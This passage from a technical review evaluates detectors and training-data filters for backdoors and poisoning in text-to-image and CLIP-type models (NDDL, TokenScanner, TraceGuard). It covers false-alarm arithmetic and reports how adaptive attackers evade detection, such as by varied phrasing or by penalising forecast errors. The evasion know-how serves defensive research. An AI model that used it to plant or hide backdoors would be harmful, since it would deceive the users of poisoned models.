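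Results also conflict on which quantities and steps carry the signal. With noise descriptors alone, NDDL had an AUROC of 62.9% on BadT2I, although one of those descriptors, the size of the latest change, is nearly the same quantity that Backdoor Sentinel used to reach 96.7%. NDDL did best in the middle 15 of 50 steps and worst in the first 15, whereas SET and NaviT2I rely on the earliest steps.

### What NDDL's bound guarantees

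The NDDL paper supports the method with an argument about a single step. Suppose that clean generation follows a rule F_t, so that r_(t+1) = F_t(r_t), and that a backdoor adds a disturbance δ_t to the result. Suppose also that the network's forecast is never further than η_t from what the rule gives. For a clean prompt, the forecasting error is then at most η_t. For a triggered prompt, it is the length of δ_t plus the network's own mistake, and that mistake can cancel at most η_t of the disturbance. Therefore:

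- clean prompt: error ≤ η_t
- triggered prompt: error ≥ ‖δ_t‖ − η_t

The two ranges are certain not to overlap only if ‖δ_t‖ − η_t > η_t, which means that the disturbance is more than twice the network's largest error. With η_t = 1, the possibilities are:

| Disturbance | Clean error | Triggered error | Certain to stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 | no |
| 1.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 | no |
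| 2.5 | 0 to 1 | 1.5 to 3.5 | yes |

A weaker backdoor may still be detectable in practice, but the bound does not guarantee it. More training can shrink the gap only so far. Many different pictures share the same short summary and then develop differently, so no network given only the summary can predict them all exactly. The argument also applies the same η_t to triggered prompts, which were not in the network's training data.

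The disturbance can also be small even when the backdoor works perfectly. Rickrolling leaves the denoiser unaltered, for example, so it draws Rick Astley much as it would for a clean prompt about him. The picture is wrong only because it doesn't match what the user typed. NDDL still detected the attack in its test, perhaps because of the uniform attention maps that T2IShield also detects. IBA and SemBD avoid such maps, and their targets are ordinary scenes with several objects. Researchers could test whether NDDL flags a target even without a backdoor by typing the target's description into a clean model. An informed attacker could also train a similar network on clean prompts and penalise large forecasting errors on triggered ones.

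### How often an alarm is right

When triggers are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. If 1 prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate raises 5,090 alarms in 100,000 prompts, of which only 95 (1.9%) are correct.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. None of the three detectors was tested on enough clean prompts to confirm a rate that low. The SET and Backdoor Sentinel tests used 500 clean prompts per attack, and NDDL's used 1,000. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 1,000 clean prompts, its true rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

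False alarm rates may be higher in ordinary use. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TokenScanner*, ran two older detectors on 840 popular LoRAs from public sites, with one clean prompt for each. NaviT2I raised a false alarm on 26.1% of them and GrainPS on 18.5%. Their recalls in the same experiment were 73.1% and 59.9%, so if 1 prompt in 1,000 were triggered, about three in a thousand alarms from either detector would be correct.

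Liu and Zhang's own detector, TokenScanner, checks the LoRA file once instead of checking every prompt. For each token in the text encoder's dictionary, it measures how strongly the LoRA changes either the token's cross-attention keys and values or its text vector. The T2IShield paper considered a search of the whole dictionary impractical, but TokenScanner needs no images and takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds. In a test on LoRAs for Stable Diffusion v1.5, it detected 96.6% of 840 backdoored files and wrongly flagged 11.0% of 840 ordinary ones. Its top five candidates included at least one token of the trigger in 99.4% of the backdoored files. A user can check an alarm by typing in those five candidates, so false alarms are much easier to deal with. A trigger that is a sentence pattern or a meaning may have no single token for the scan to find.

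Checking alarms matters even more when the next step alters the model. At a precision of 1.9%, about 49 of every 50 repairs made with Backdoor Sentinel's method would start from a clean prompt, unless someone first compared the suspect image with one from another model.

### TraceGuard: filtering the training pairs

A developer with a suspect dataset can remove poisoned pairs before training. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a few poisoned pairs can change a model only if they recur and push it in the same direction. Such pairs should therefore leave patterns across the dataset, even when each one looks plausible.

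TraceGuard uses a ready-made CLIP model to find the ten most similar pictures and the ten most similar captions for each pair, then computes six features:

- how well the caption matches the captions of similar pictures
- how well the picture matches the pictures of similar captions
- whether moving from similar pictures to similar captions leads to the same pairs as moving in the opposite order
- how much less similar a pair's neighbours are in one medium than in the other
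- how common the most frequent phrase in the caption is in the dataset
- how much deleting one phrase improves the caption's match with the captions of similar pictures

The program combines these features into five rankings and, for each pair, counts how many rankings place it in the most suspicious tenth. The share of poisoned pairs is unknown, so the program also has to choose what fraction p to remove. It tries several fixed values and picks the one that maximises p · (c − 2), where c is the average count among the top pairs minus the average among the rest.

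Suppose the top 5% of pairs have an average count of 4.2 and the rest 0.3. Then c is 3.9 and the score is 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095. If the next 5% of pairs have an average of only 1.0, widening the selection to 10% lowers c to about 2.3 and the score to about 0.03, so the program stops at 5%. It then checks whether the selected pairs share an uncommon phrase. If they do, it can instead select every pair with that phrase, which may recover poisoned pairs that ranked lower.

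Over 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned pairs and 5.4% of clean ones. For 13 of the attacks, the success rate was at most 1% after training on the remaining data. The tests covered CLIP-type models, image encoders, and models that answer questions about pictures in text, but no image generators. The signals may carry over to generators, because their poisoned pairs also link a recurring phrase to a recurring picture, but nobody has published a test of this.

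Against one attack, TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack's success rate still rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. Against another, it missed the poisoned pairs at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%. Missing them at low rates would be a serious limitation for datasets scraped from the web, where poisoned pairs are usually rare.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method and varied their wording or pictures. One such attack cut recall to 1%, but its success rate without any defence also fell, from 87.4% to 8.1%. Another used two alternative phrasings, which cut recall to 12.7% and raised the success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. Poisoned pairs for image generators that replace words with synonyms, like the 2026 pairs with accurate captions, could have a similar effect. Silent Branding's pairs would be even harder to detect, because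 their captions are unchanged and match the pictures.

TraceGuard also removed 5% to 10% of the pairs from clean single-source datasets and 20% from a clean mixture of sources, so a developer cannot treat a removed pair as evidence of an attack.
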